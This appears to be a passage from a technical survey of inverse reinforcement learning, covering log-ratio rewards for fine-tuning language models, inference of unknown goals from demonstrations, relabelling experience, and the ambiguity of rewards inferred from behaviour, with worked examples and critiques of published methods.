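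A log-policy reward cannot improve the policy it came from, because that policy is already soft-optimal for it. Li and colleagues instead score each token by $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}-\log\pi_{\text{half}}$, where $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is the same model halfway through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further by reinforcement learning with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the resulting models with the fine-tuned ones on three sets of instructions, with ties counted as half a win. The last column gives the AlpacaEval results when the reward omits the $\log\pi_{\text{half}}$ term.

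| Base model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | AlpacaEval, no subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 50.6% |

All the benefit depends on subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities. Li and colleagues explain that log-probabilities are never positive, so a policy that maximises their sum learns to stop early, and the subtraction cancels this bias. It also changes the target. If a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ holds the new policy near the fine-tuned one, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{half}})^{1/\lambda}$, which moves further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving. Suppose the demonstrators use a phrase 80% of the time, and fine-tuning has raised the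 model's probability from 50% at the halfway point to exactly 80%. With $\lambda=1$, the second stage raises it to 94%, and the forward KL from the demonstrators rises from zero to 0.115. The new policy therefore imitates the demonstrators less closely, though a judge may well prefer its output.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) uses the same kind of reward, with the pretrained model in place of the halfway checkpoint. With a KL penalty of weight one towards the pretrained model, the optimal policy is exactly the fine-tuned model. The optimal policy moves beyond it only if the weight is smaller.

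The reward model in *Inverse-RLignment* is a learned version of the same ratio. Sun and van der Schaar collected about 25,600 GPT-4 answers to prompts about harmlessness and about 42,700 to prompts about helpfulness. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the harmlessness answers and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the helpfulness answers, then trained a classifier to tell each fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The best possible classifier's score is $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{init}})$, where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the original. They left GPT-4's answers out of this step because a classifier could recognise them by style without learning anything about quality.

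At test time the fine-tuned model wrote several answers, and the classifier picked one. GPT-4 preferred the chosen answer to the fine-tuned model's ordinary output by 67.7% to 17.6% on harmlessness and 93.2% to 2.9% on helpfulness. Against a reward model trained on human preferences, the classifier won 42.2% to 22.7% on harmlessness and lost 31.8% to 38.3% on helpfulness. These are large effects for a reward that used no preference labels. But GPT-4 was both the demonstrator and the judge, the classifier had several answers to choose from while fine-tuning gave one, and the chosen answers were, by the paper's estimate, about 10 nats of KL from the fine-tuned model. The comparison therefore shows that the reward can pick out answers GPT-4 likes, but not that inverse reinforcement learning reproduces the demonstrators' distribution more faithfully than fine-tuning, which directly minimises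 divergence from that distribution.

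## Inferring an unknown goal or task (2019 to 2026)

Records of behaviour often omit the goal or task. A taxi's GPS log contains the route but not the passenger's request, and a robotics laboratory may keep demonstrations without noting the task for each. The learner then has to infer the goal or task label $g$ as well as the reward. The chain rule splits the joint KL over labels and trajectories into a KL between the trajectory marginals, which can be minimised using unlabelled data, and an expected KL between the distributions of $g$ given the trajectory, which unlabelled data cannot determine.

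### What unlabelled trajectories can settle

If the expert and the model share a label distribution $p(g)$, the averaged conditional objective equals the joint KL, and the chain rule for KL gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(g)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_E(\tau\mid g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g))\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{p_E(\tau)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_E(g\mid\tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(g\mid\tau))\big].$$

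Here $p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_g p(g)\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g)$ is the model's marginal distribution over trajectories, averaged over labels. The first term on the right compares the two marginals, and a learner can minimise it by maximum likelihood on unlabelled demonstrations. The second term compares posteriors, the probabilities of each label given the trajectory. It depends on $p_E(g\mid\tau)$, which a learner can estimate only from labelled data.

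In the earlier example, the two goals are equally common and each has a usual route. The expert takes the north route on 90% of trips to goal 1 and 10% of trips to goal 2, so each route accounts for half of all trips.

| Model's probability of the north route, for goals 1 and 2 | KL between marginals | Expected KL between posteriors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
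| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 1.758 | 1.758 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.097 | 0.184 |

The model with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 fits the unlabelled data perfectly, even though its labels are swapped. Maximum likelihood would therefore select it over the model with 0.9 and 0.5, which is much closer to the expert but fits the unlabelled data worse.

Swapping the labels is harmless if they are only names for groups of trajectories. If goal 1 is a real destination, a user who asks for it will get goal 2's usual route nine times in ten, and correcting this takes a few labelled demonstrations. The model with 0.5 and 0.5 ignores the goal, as a pooled model does, but longer trajectories can reveal this. If each trajectory contains two trips to the same goal, with the route chosen independently each time, the expert repeats a route 82% of the time. The model with 0.5 and 0.5 predicts 50%, so its marginal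 KL rises to 0.222, while the swapped model's remains zero.

### The posterior over goals

Once the learner has a reward for each goal, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal for a new trajectory. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, substituting the exponential model gives

$$p(g\mid\tau)=\frac{p(g)\,p(\tau\mid g)}{p(\tau)}\;\propto\;p(g)\,\exp\big(R_g(\tau)-\log Z_g\big).$$

The log-partition function matters because it differs between goals. Suppose only two trajectories are possible and two tasks are equally likely. Task 1 gives a reward of 5 for the first trajectory and 4 for the second, while task 2 gives 0 and 2. Both trajectories have higher rewards under task 1, so a learner that compares raw rewards assigns both to task 1. But an agent would usually choose the first trajectory under task 1 and the second under task 2.

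| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\log Z_g$ | 5.31 | 2.13 |
| Probability of choosing the first trajectory | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Probability of choosing the second trajectory | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Posterior after the first trajectory | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Posterior after the second trajectory | 0.23 | 0.77 |

After the second trajectory, task 2 has a probability of 0.77. Without the log-partition term, the formula would instead give task 1 a probability of 0.88. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues warn in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) that assigning each trajectory to the task with the highest reward would send most trajectories to the easiest task. Subtracting $\log Z_g$ also makes the answer independent of any constant added to a task's rewards.

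With random dynamics, the path model's posterior treats luck as evidence about goals. Take the choice between a safe action and a risky one that pays +2 or −4 with equal probability, and suppose the agent is equally likely to care about the payoff or to be indifferent to it. If the agent takes the risk and wins, the path model gives a probability of 0.76 that it cares. If it loses, the probability is 0.008. The agent made the same decision both times. The causal model's posterior depends only on the decisions:

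$$p(g\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p(g)\prod_t\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t).$$

It gives 0.35 in both cases, since an agent that cares takes the risk 27% of the time and an indifferent one 50%. Correcting the earlier formula requires subtracting the transition noise as well as replacing $\log Z_g$ with the soft value, because $R_g(\tau)$ would still include the effect of luck.

### Fitting a mixture

If the rewards are also unknown, the learner can fit all of them at once by maximising the average of $\log\sum_g p(g)\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g)$, the mixture log-likelihood. Its gradient for one demonstration is

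$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_g p_\theta(g\mid\tau)\,\big(\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau,g)-\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta(g)\big).$$

Each demonstration therefore counts towards every goal's reward, in proportion to that goal's posterior probability. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between computing these posteriors under the current rewards and running inverse reinforcement learning separately for each goal, with the posteriors as weights. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) applies this method with neural-network rewards to a radar that divides its time among several tasks. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces the EM approach to Babes and colleagues in 2011. In 2012, Choi and Kim introduced a Bayesian method based on a Dirichlet process, which can infer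 the number of goals from the data. Arora and colleagues combined the Dirichlet process with maximum-entropy learning in 2021.

The mixture log-likelihood is generally not concave, even when the rewards are linear, so the result of EM can depend on its starting point. If EM starts on the two-trip data with north-route probabilities of 0.6 for goal 1 and 0.4 for goal 2, the probability for goal 1 rises to 0.66, 0.74, 0.82, 0.87 and 0.89 in the first five rounds and converges to 0.9. If the starting values are 0.4 and 0.6, EM converges to the swapped solution. If both are 0.5, every posterior is also 0.5 and the probabilities stay at 0.5.

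When there are many possible goals, an exact posterior may be too expensive to compute. The learner can use an approximation $q(g\mid\tau)$ and minimise

$$J(q,\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau)\,q(g\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(g)\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{p_E(\tau)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(g\mid\tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(g\mid\tau))\big].$$

This is the chain rule again, with invented labels in place of the expert's. $J$ is never smaller than the marginal KL, and the two are equal when $q$ is the model's exact posterior. Apart from the expert's entropy, $-J$ is the average of the evidence lower bound (ELBO) used throughout variational inference:

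$$\mathrm{ELBO}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{q(g\mid\tau)}\big[\log p(g)+\log p_\theta(\tau\mid g)-\log q(g\mid\tau)\big].$$

The variational bound still requires estimating a partition function for each goal, because $\log p_\theta(\tau\mid g)$ contains $-\log Z_\theta(g)$.

A person may also change goals partway through a demonstration. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns each step a probability distribution over $K$ possible rewards, using what the learner can observe at that step, and fits the model by EM.

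### When the number of goals is wrong

The number of components in a mixture has to be chosen, because the demonstrations do not specify it. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a wrong choice affects Ess-InfoGAIL. This extension of GAIL gives the policy a discrete code for each kind of behaviour and needs labels for a few demonstrations. For each simulated robot, they trained three or six expert policies, took 100 demonstrations from each policy, and ran Ess-InfoGAIL with three, six and twelve codes.

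The paper's own method, CoMI-IRL, does not require the number of groups as an input. It trains a transformer to place similar trajectories close together, finds groups among them, and only then fits a separate reward to each group. The scores below measure how well the inferred groups match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Robot | True number | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 codes | 6 codes | 12 codes | CoMI-IRL |
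|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best with the correct number of groups on every robot. Some groups were easy to find, though, since K-means, a basic clustering algorithm, separated the groups perfectly on Pusher and Hopper when given the correct number.

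On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups instead of six, because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. A reward fitted to one elbow position penalises the other, although the true reward does not depend on the elbow position. On a scale where 0 means an equivalent reward, the average distance between these separate rewards and the true one was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes. Taking the higher of the two elbow rewards reduced the distance to 0.54.

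Grouping trajectories by behaviour assumes that those that look different have different goals. In the example with one trip per trajectory, it would put all the north-route trips in one group, making the goal appear to determine the route completely, even though the expert takes the less usual route one time in ten.

### Learning a new task from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) proposed PEMIRL, a method that trains on unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks and then infers the reward for a new task from a single demonstration. An inference network $q(g\mid\tau)$ takes a demonstration $\tau$ and produces a context $g$, a short vector that replaces the task label. The reward network takes $g$ as an extra input.

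Yu and colleagues observed that a learner could simply ignore $g$, and added a term to discourage this. The objective is to maximise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p(g)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_E(\tau\mid g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p(g)\,p_\theta(\tau\mid g)}\big[\log q(g\mid\tau)\big].$$

Up to a constant, the second term is a lower bound on the mutual information between the context and the model's trajectories. The term is high when the inference network can recover the context from the behaviour that the context produces. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this combination of maximum likelihood and mutual information as the general form of context-based methods.

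The first term requires the expert's behaviour for each context, which unlabelled data does not include. In practice, the learner draws a demonstration, samples a context for it from $q$, and treats that context as the true one. If $p(g)$ is the resulting distribution of contexts, the first term becomes $-J(q,\theta)$.

In the two-route example, at least three models have $J=0$: one that ignores the goal, one that matches the expert's 90% and 10%, and one in which the goal determines the route. Their information terms are −0.693, −0.325 and 0. The objective therefore ranks the model that ignores the goal last, but it ranks the model in which the goal determines the route above the true model, which matches the expert. Giving the information term a smaller weight, as Yu and colleagues did in their experiments, does not change this ranking, because all three models have the same $J$.

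The paper gives a single partition function $Z(\theta)$ for all contexts, but its gradient subtracts the average for the same context, so the algorithm in effect uses a separate partition function for each. The learner needs samples from $p_\theta(\tau\mid g)$ and takes them from its own policy. Yu and colleagues prove that an optimal policy produces this distribution when the dynamics are deterministic.

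PEMIRL was tested on four simulated tasks. Two were also tested with the environment changed after the demonstration, by moving a maze's barrier to the other side or disabling two legs of a four-legged robot. The scores below for the changed environments are from new policies trained on each method's learned reward. AIRL had no context variable, and Meta-InfoGAIL had one but mainly learned a policy.

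| Method | Maze | Maze, barrier moved | Ant | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 | 969 | 331 |
| AIRL | −18.2 | −29.1 | 128 | −76 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | −29.7 | 872 | −39 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | −9.0 | 846 | 153 |

In the original environments, PEMIRL was no better than Meta-InfoGAIL at imitation. It did better when the old behaviour no longer worked and the agent needed to know the goal. In a separate comparison on the altered maze, PEMIRL scored −14.1 with the information term and −39.2 without it. With a small amount of random movement added to that maze, about 1 centimetre per step in a maze 60 by 100 centimetres, PEMIRL still did better than an imitation method, scoring −17.4 against −30.6. These scores measure how useful the inferred contexts were, not whether the inference network's probabilities were correct.

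### Relabelling experience as inverse reinforcement learning

Goal inference is also useful to an agent learning from its own experience. An agent that tries to reach one place and ends up at another has still produced a good example of reaching the second place. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore relabels each trajectory with the state it reached. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that this relabelling is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, and extended it to tasks other than reaching a state.

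The analysis starts from the target distribution $p(\tau,g)=p(g)\,p(\tau\mid g)$, in which every trajectory is soft-optimal for its task. The objective is to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q(\tau,g)\,\|\,p(\tau,g))$, where $q(\tau,g)$ is the joint distribution of the agent's experience. This is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning when the tasks are fixed and the agent can change its behaviour. If the agent can instead change only the task labels on fixed trajectories, the best labels follow the posterior $p(g\mid\tau)$.

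Hindsight replay is the special case in which the reward is 0 if the trajectory ends at the goal and $-\infty$ otherwise. The posterior then gives probability one to the state where the trajectory ended, since every other goal has reward $-\infty$. The log-partition therefore has no effect, which explains how the earlier method could work without one.

Two lemmas measure the benefit of relabelling. The first proves that relabelling never increases the KL to the target, because the original labels are among the options. The second proves that the reduction is at least

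$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(g\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(g\mid\tau))\big],$$

the divergence between the old labels and the posterior. The chain rule gives a stronger result, that the reduction equals this quantity exactly. Before relabelling, the joint KL is the divergence between marginals plus this term, and relabelling makes the term zero while leaving the marginals unchanged.

In the two-task example, an untrained agent receives each task half the time and picks a trajectory at random. The joint KL to the target is 0.277. Relabelling reduces it to 0.011, which is the divergence between an even split of trajectories and the target's split of 43% and 57%. If the agent then clones the relabelled experience, it chooses the first trajectory 79% of the time for task 1 and the second 85% of the time for task 2, compared with 73% and 88% for the soft-optimal policy. One round of relabelling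 therefore turns random behaviour into a nearly soft-optimal policy, although the example is unusually easy because it has only two trajectories.

In larger problems the agent has to estimate $\log Z_g$. Eysenbach and colleagues express it as the highest expected reward plus action entropy that any policy can achieve. This holds only when the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. Their algorithm instead averages exponentiated values over a batch of 32 stored transitions, though the printed approximation omits the logarithm. The average gives more weight to what the agent has done often, so it measures a task's difficulty relative to the agent's past experience.

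They compared relabelling methods on six goal-reaching tasks, including some with a four-legged robot or robot arms. Relabelling with inverse reinforcement learning was at least as fast as hindsight replay and the other methods on every task. On versions of two tasks with much smaller targets, it was the only method to make progress. It also helped on three sets of tasks to which the earlier methods did not apply, such as walking with different weights on speed, height and effort.

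In another set of experiments they discarded the task labels of existing demonstrations: 1,000 each for a running robot and a four-legged robot, and 900 covering nine tasks at a desk. Inferring the labels before cloning gave much higher rewards than cloning all the demonstrations together, which did no better than random behaviour. When they added a constant to one task's reward, the method without the log-partition assigned that task's label to too many demonstrations and performed poorly, while the full method was unaffected. All these experiments gave the agent each task's reward, so it had to infer only the labels.

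The appendix reports some less favourable results. Relabelling all the stored experience was often worse than relabelling none, so the researchers relabelled half. Random relabelling also performed strongly once they tuned the number of updates per step. An EM-style algorithm that alternated between relabelling and policy learning did not beat ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

### Reverse KL over labels and forward KL over rewards

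Eysenbach and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as minimising a reverse KL, whereas fitting a reward minimises a forward KL. Both are correct because they concern different unknowns. In $J(q,\theta)$, the label distribution $q$ is in the first argument of the KL and the reward parameters $\theta$ are in the second. Choosing labels with the rewards fixed is therefore a reverse KL problem, and choosing rewards with the labels fixed is a forward KL problem. EM alternates between the two. If $q$ can match the posterior exactly, both directions give the same best labels.

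The label can also be the reward parameters themselves. For $N$ independent demonstrations with empirical distribution $\hat p$, the posterior is

$$p(\theta\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\exp\big(-N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p_\theta)\big).$$

With a flat prior, the most probable reward is therefore the one that minimises forward KL from the sample. As $N$ grows, the posterior concentrates around that reward, or around all such rewards if there are several.

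In *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo and Seo (2022) learn rewards for unlabelled sub-tasks that change during a demonstration. They present their objective as a special case of the relabelling objective, equating maximising $\log q(g\mid\cdot)$ with minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(g))$. With $K$ equally likely labels, that KL is $\log K+\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$, so maximising $\log q(g\mid\cdot)$ for labels drawn from $q$ increases the KL. The claimed connection therefore seems to have the wrong sign.

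### From reward inference to goal inference

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, by Kathryn Wantlin, Chongyi Zheng and Ben Eysenbach, introduces CIRL, a method that trains an agent without demonstrations or external rewards. The agent chooses states it has rarely visited as goals, practises reaching them, and trains a network $q(g\mid\tau)$ to predict the goal from the resulting trajectory. When later given one demonstration, it infers the goal and runs its policy for that goal, with no further training.

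Wantlin and colleagues claim that this solves the maximum-entropy problem. The *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* poster, from the 2026 ICML conference, writes the reduction in one line:

$$\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_E(\tau)}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]\;\longrightarrow\;\arg\max_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*(\tau,g)}\big[\log q_\xi(g\mid\tau)\big].$$

The left-hand problem averages over the expert's trajectories and adjusts a reward. The right-hand problem averages over trajectories from the agent's soft-optimal policy, with joint distribution $p^*(\tau,g)$, and adjusts the parameters $\xi$ of the inference network.

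The proof first turns the averaged conditional KL into a joint KL, which requires the expert and the agent to draw goals from the same prior. It then applies the chain rule, replaces the marginal likelihood with the ELBO, and equates minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p_E(\tau)\,\|\,p^*(\tau))$ over $\theta$ with minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_\xi(g\mid\tau)\,\|\,p^*(g\mid\tau))$ over $\xi$. But the divergence between marginals does not depend on $\xi$, and if the goal fully determines the reward, there is no $\theta$ to adjust. The proof also drops the chain rule's other term, the divergence between the expert's and the model's posteriors.

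The last step replaces the ELBO with a loss that needs only samples:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p^*(\tau,g)}\big[\log q_\xi(g\mid\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p^*(\tau)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*(g\mid\tau)\,\|\,q_\xi(g\mid\tau))\big]+\text{constant}.$$

Minimising this loss gives the correct posterior for the agent's own behaviour without computing a partition function. In the two-task example, if an agent practises both tasks equally, 77% of its second trajectories come from task 2, and the network learns that frequency directly. This is a sound method of Bayesian inference among fixed rewards. But the expert does not appear in the loss, so training can neither reduce nor measure the forward KL from the expert.

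The inferred posterior is correct for the expert only under three conditions, and each can fail in a different way.

- **A shared prior.** In the two-route example, an agent that practises both goals equally gives goal 1 a probability of 0.9 after seeing the north route. If real users choose goal 1 only 10% of the time, the correct probability is 0.5. CIRL's preference for rarely visited states makes some mismatch likely, though a long demonstration can outweigh the prior.
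- **An expert who pursues one of the goals.** Suppose the expert always takes a third route, which has probability 0.001 under goal 1 and 0.0001 under goal 2. The posterior gives goal 1 a probability of 0.91, although its forward KL from the expert is 6.9 nats. The network would also have seen this route in only about one training trajectory in 1,800, so its actual answer could be anything.
- **An optimal policy.** Suppose the agent always reaches goal 1 when asked, but when asked for goal 2 it succeeds only 20% of the time and otherwise ends at goal 1. A demonstration that ends at goal 1 then gets a 44% probability of goal 2, because the network has learned from the agent's failures.

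A learner could detect the second problem by computing the likelihood of the demonstrated actions under the policy for the inferred goal. If this likelihood is very low, the inferred goal doesn't explain the demonstration well, and perhaps no goal does.

An observer with the correct posterior can still infer the wrong goal. In the two-task example, always choosing the more probable task is wrong for 19% of demonstrations, and no other rule does better given only one trajectory.

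The proof also assumes that an optimal policy's trajectories follow the path model, which is true only with deterministic dynamics and a fixed start. The algorithm, however, learns from real trajectories, so its target is the causal model's posterior. In the risky-action example, it would give 0.35 instead of rewarding luck.

CIRL usually represents $q$ as a product of factors, one for each step. Wantlin and colleagues show that the true posterior has this form, because total reward is a sum over steps and $\log Z_g$ can be divided among those steps. But their implementation makes each factor a Gaussian, and a product of Gaussians has a single peak. If a demonstration fits two distant goals equally well, $q$ will peak at a point between them.

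### Inferring rewards from visit counts

Wantlin and colleagues contrast CIRL with imitation based on forward-backward (FB) representations. An FB model learns, from experience without rewards, how often different policies visit each state, and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for any reward. Imitating an expert still requires inferring the expert's reward. One rule assigns higher reward to states the expert visits more often. Wantlin and colleagues object that someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding does not enjoy flying twice as much as weddings.

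Their counterexample has two states. The agent starts in $s_1$, where action $a_1$ keeps it there and action $a_2$ moves it to $s_2$ with probability one half. Once in $s_2$, it stays. The expert wants to reach $s_2$ and always chooses $a_2$. With discount factor $\gamma$, the expert's share of discounted time in the starting state is

$$\rho_E(s_1)=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2},$$

which exceeds one half when $\gamma<2/3$. At $\gamma=0.5$, for example, the shares are 2/3 for $s_1$ and 1/3 for $s_2$. The rule gives $s_1$ the higher reward, and the imitator chooses $a_1$ and never leaves.

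Most applications use a much higher discount factor, and at $\gamma=0.9$ the rule gives the right answer in this example. The rule still fails if the goal is hard enough to reach. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert still spends more discounted time in $s_1$ if each attempt to leave succeeds less than about 1% of the time.

*Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways of using an FB model, and the counterexample applies to one of them. This method, based on visits, sets the reward to $\rho_E(s)/\rho(s)$, where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data, so the counterexample implicitly assumes that $\rho$ is even. If 80% of the training data came from $s_1$, the rewards at $\gamma=0.5$ would be 0.83 for $s_1$ and 1.67 for $s_2$, and the imitator would behave correctly. Another method in the paper chooses the FB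 policy under which the expert's actions are most likely, and it would identify $a_2$ immediately.

Pirotta and colleagues tested these methods with a single demonstration on simulated control tasks. The visit-based rule achieved 68.8% of the expert's return and the likelihood-based rule 68.2%, so the inconsistency did not visibly reduce performance there. An FB method that took its goals from the demonstration achieved 76.6%, on tasks that suited it.

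### How well goal inference worked

Wantlin and colleagues tested CIRL on a two-jointed arm, an arm that pushes an object, a four-legged robot and several mazes. They drew 2,000 goals, recorded an expert's attempt at each, and measured the imitator's return as a fraction of the expert's. CIRL outperformed both FB, another method that learns without rewards, and a baseline that copied the action from the most similar demonstrated state. CIRL also outperformed an FB model trained on the expert's data. The experts were goal-reaching policies from the same family of algorithms, so these tests satisfied the condition that the expert pursues one of the available goals.

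Much of CIRL's advantage over FB came from how well each method had learned to reach goals during training, rather than from goal inference. When both methods used the last state of the demonstration as the goal, FB achieved only a small fraction of CIRL's score. Giving FB the goal that CIRL had inferred improved its performance but did not close the gap.

Further comparisons showed that knowing the true goal would have removed most of CIRL's shortfall on the pushing task. Wantlin and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall on the four-legged robot to practising on a different distribution of goals from the one used in the test. In every environment, the network with one factor per step outperformed one that read the whole trajectory at once.

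The experiments also included three tasks whose rewards do not specify a goal state, in which the four-legged robot had to run forward, jump or flip. With goals expanded to include height and velocity, CIRL had lower regret than FB, meaning its return was closer to the expert's. This suggests that a suitable goal can summarise some more general rewards. However, all the policies came from a single training seed, so the experiments do not show how much the results vary between runs. They also used an entropy weight of 0.00001, whereas the theory sets it to 1. The smaller weight makes the model of the expert almost deterministic, so the tests provide little evidence about inferring goals from experts who often make mistakes.

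## What the fitted reward reveals about the expert's reward (2017 to 2026)

A learner that matches the expert's behaviour exactly can still have the wrong reward. In the simplest case, the reward is off by a constant. Adding $c$ to every trajectory's reward multiplies both the weights $e^{R(\tau)}$ and their sum $Z$ by $e^c$, so no probability changes. The commuter who takes the bridge nine times as often as the tunnel could have rewards of 2.2 and 0, or of 102.2 and 100. The forward KL is zero for both pairs, because only the difference, log 9 (about 2.2), affects the model.

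Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the trajectory distribution unchanged only if all trajectories have the same length. For example, the driver who can go round either of two loops before parking gets a reward of −1 per loop. Adding 0.5 per loop increases the weight of longer trips relative to shorter ones, enough here to make $Z$ infinite.

### Potential shaping

Reward can also move from one step to another without affecting behaviour. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

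$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]-\Phi(s).$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this change, potential shaping, in 1999. To see its effect on a soft-optimal agent, work backwards from the end of an episode, where the potential is zero. Suppose that the new soft value at the next step is $V_{t+1}-\Phi$. Then

$$Q'_t(s,a)=r'(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')-\Phi(s')]=Q_t(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

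Every action in a state loses the same amount, so $V'_t(s)=V_t(s)-\Phi(s)$ and the policy $e^{Q'_t-V'_t}$ equals the old one.

In the earlier example, the expert chooses between a safe action and a risky one that leads with equal probability to a good state, worth +2, or a bad state, worth −4. Here the potentials of these two states are 2 and −4, and all other potentials are zero.

| | Safe action | Risky action | Good state | Bad state |
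|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The soft-optimal agent takes the risk 27% of the time under both rewards, but the second reward penalises the risky action itself and does not depend on what happens afterwards.

The path model lacks this invariance. It gives the risky action a probability of 0.787 under the original reward and 0.269 under the shaped reward, which no longer depends on chance. Its prediction would stay the same only if the shaping used the potential of the state actually reached next, because the potentials would then cancel along every trajectory.

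### Which rewards fit a given policy

Cao and colleagues prove that potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in a single environment. If $\pi$ is the expert's policy, with every action having positive probability, and $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy, the compatible rewards are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a].$$

Any function $v$ gives a reward compatible with the policy, and $v is the soft value under that reward, so the policy alone contains no information about the value function. Setting $v=0$ gives the log-policy reward.

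Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. In a problem with 16 states and 4 actions, the reward has 64 numbers and the policy fixes 48 combinations of them, which leaves 16 degrees of freedom. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also free in situations that a soft-optimal agent reaches with probability zero.

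A soft-optimal expert still reveals more than a perfectly optimal one. The ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference in their values:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

If the bridge, tunnel and ferry have scores of 3, 2 and 1, a soft-optimal commuter takes them on 67%, 24% and 9% of mornings, so an observer could tell which route the commuter would take most often if the bridge closed.

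The assumed model of the expert thus determines how much of the reward remains ambiguous. Joar Skalse and colleagues have compared these ambiguities systematically. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) describe their framework as comparing the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert with those that fit other kinds of expert, including optimal ones. A reward that can also depend on the next state has a further invariance, because only its average over next states affects behaviour. If traffic jams occur on one morning in five, a commuter who loses 5 in each jam behaves like one who loses 1 on every crossing. The two would behave differently if jams became more common.

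Cao and colleagues also suggest that maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a myopic expert, because the path model's formula matches their soft-optimal agent only when the value function is constant. Their agent, however, discounts future rewards. If there is no discounting, the dynamics are deterministic and the start state is fixed, the path model coincides with the causal model, so it also describes experts who plan ahead.

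### Scale and temperature

The theorem assumes that the learner knows $\lambda$, often called the temperature. In practice the learner does not know it, and the policy depends only on the ratio $r/\lambda$. A commuter who takes the bridge nine times in ten might value it at 2.2 minutes more than the tunnel if the temperature is 1 minute, or at 22 minutes more if the temperature is 10 minutes. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, so watching the commuter elsewhere would not show which value is right.

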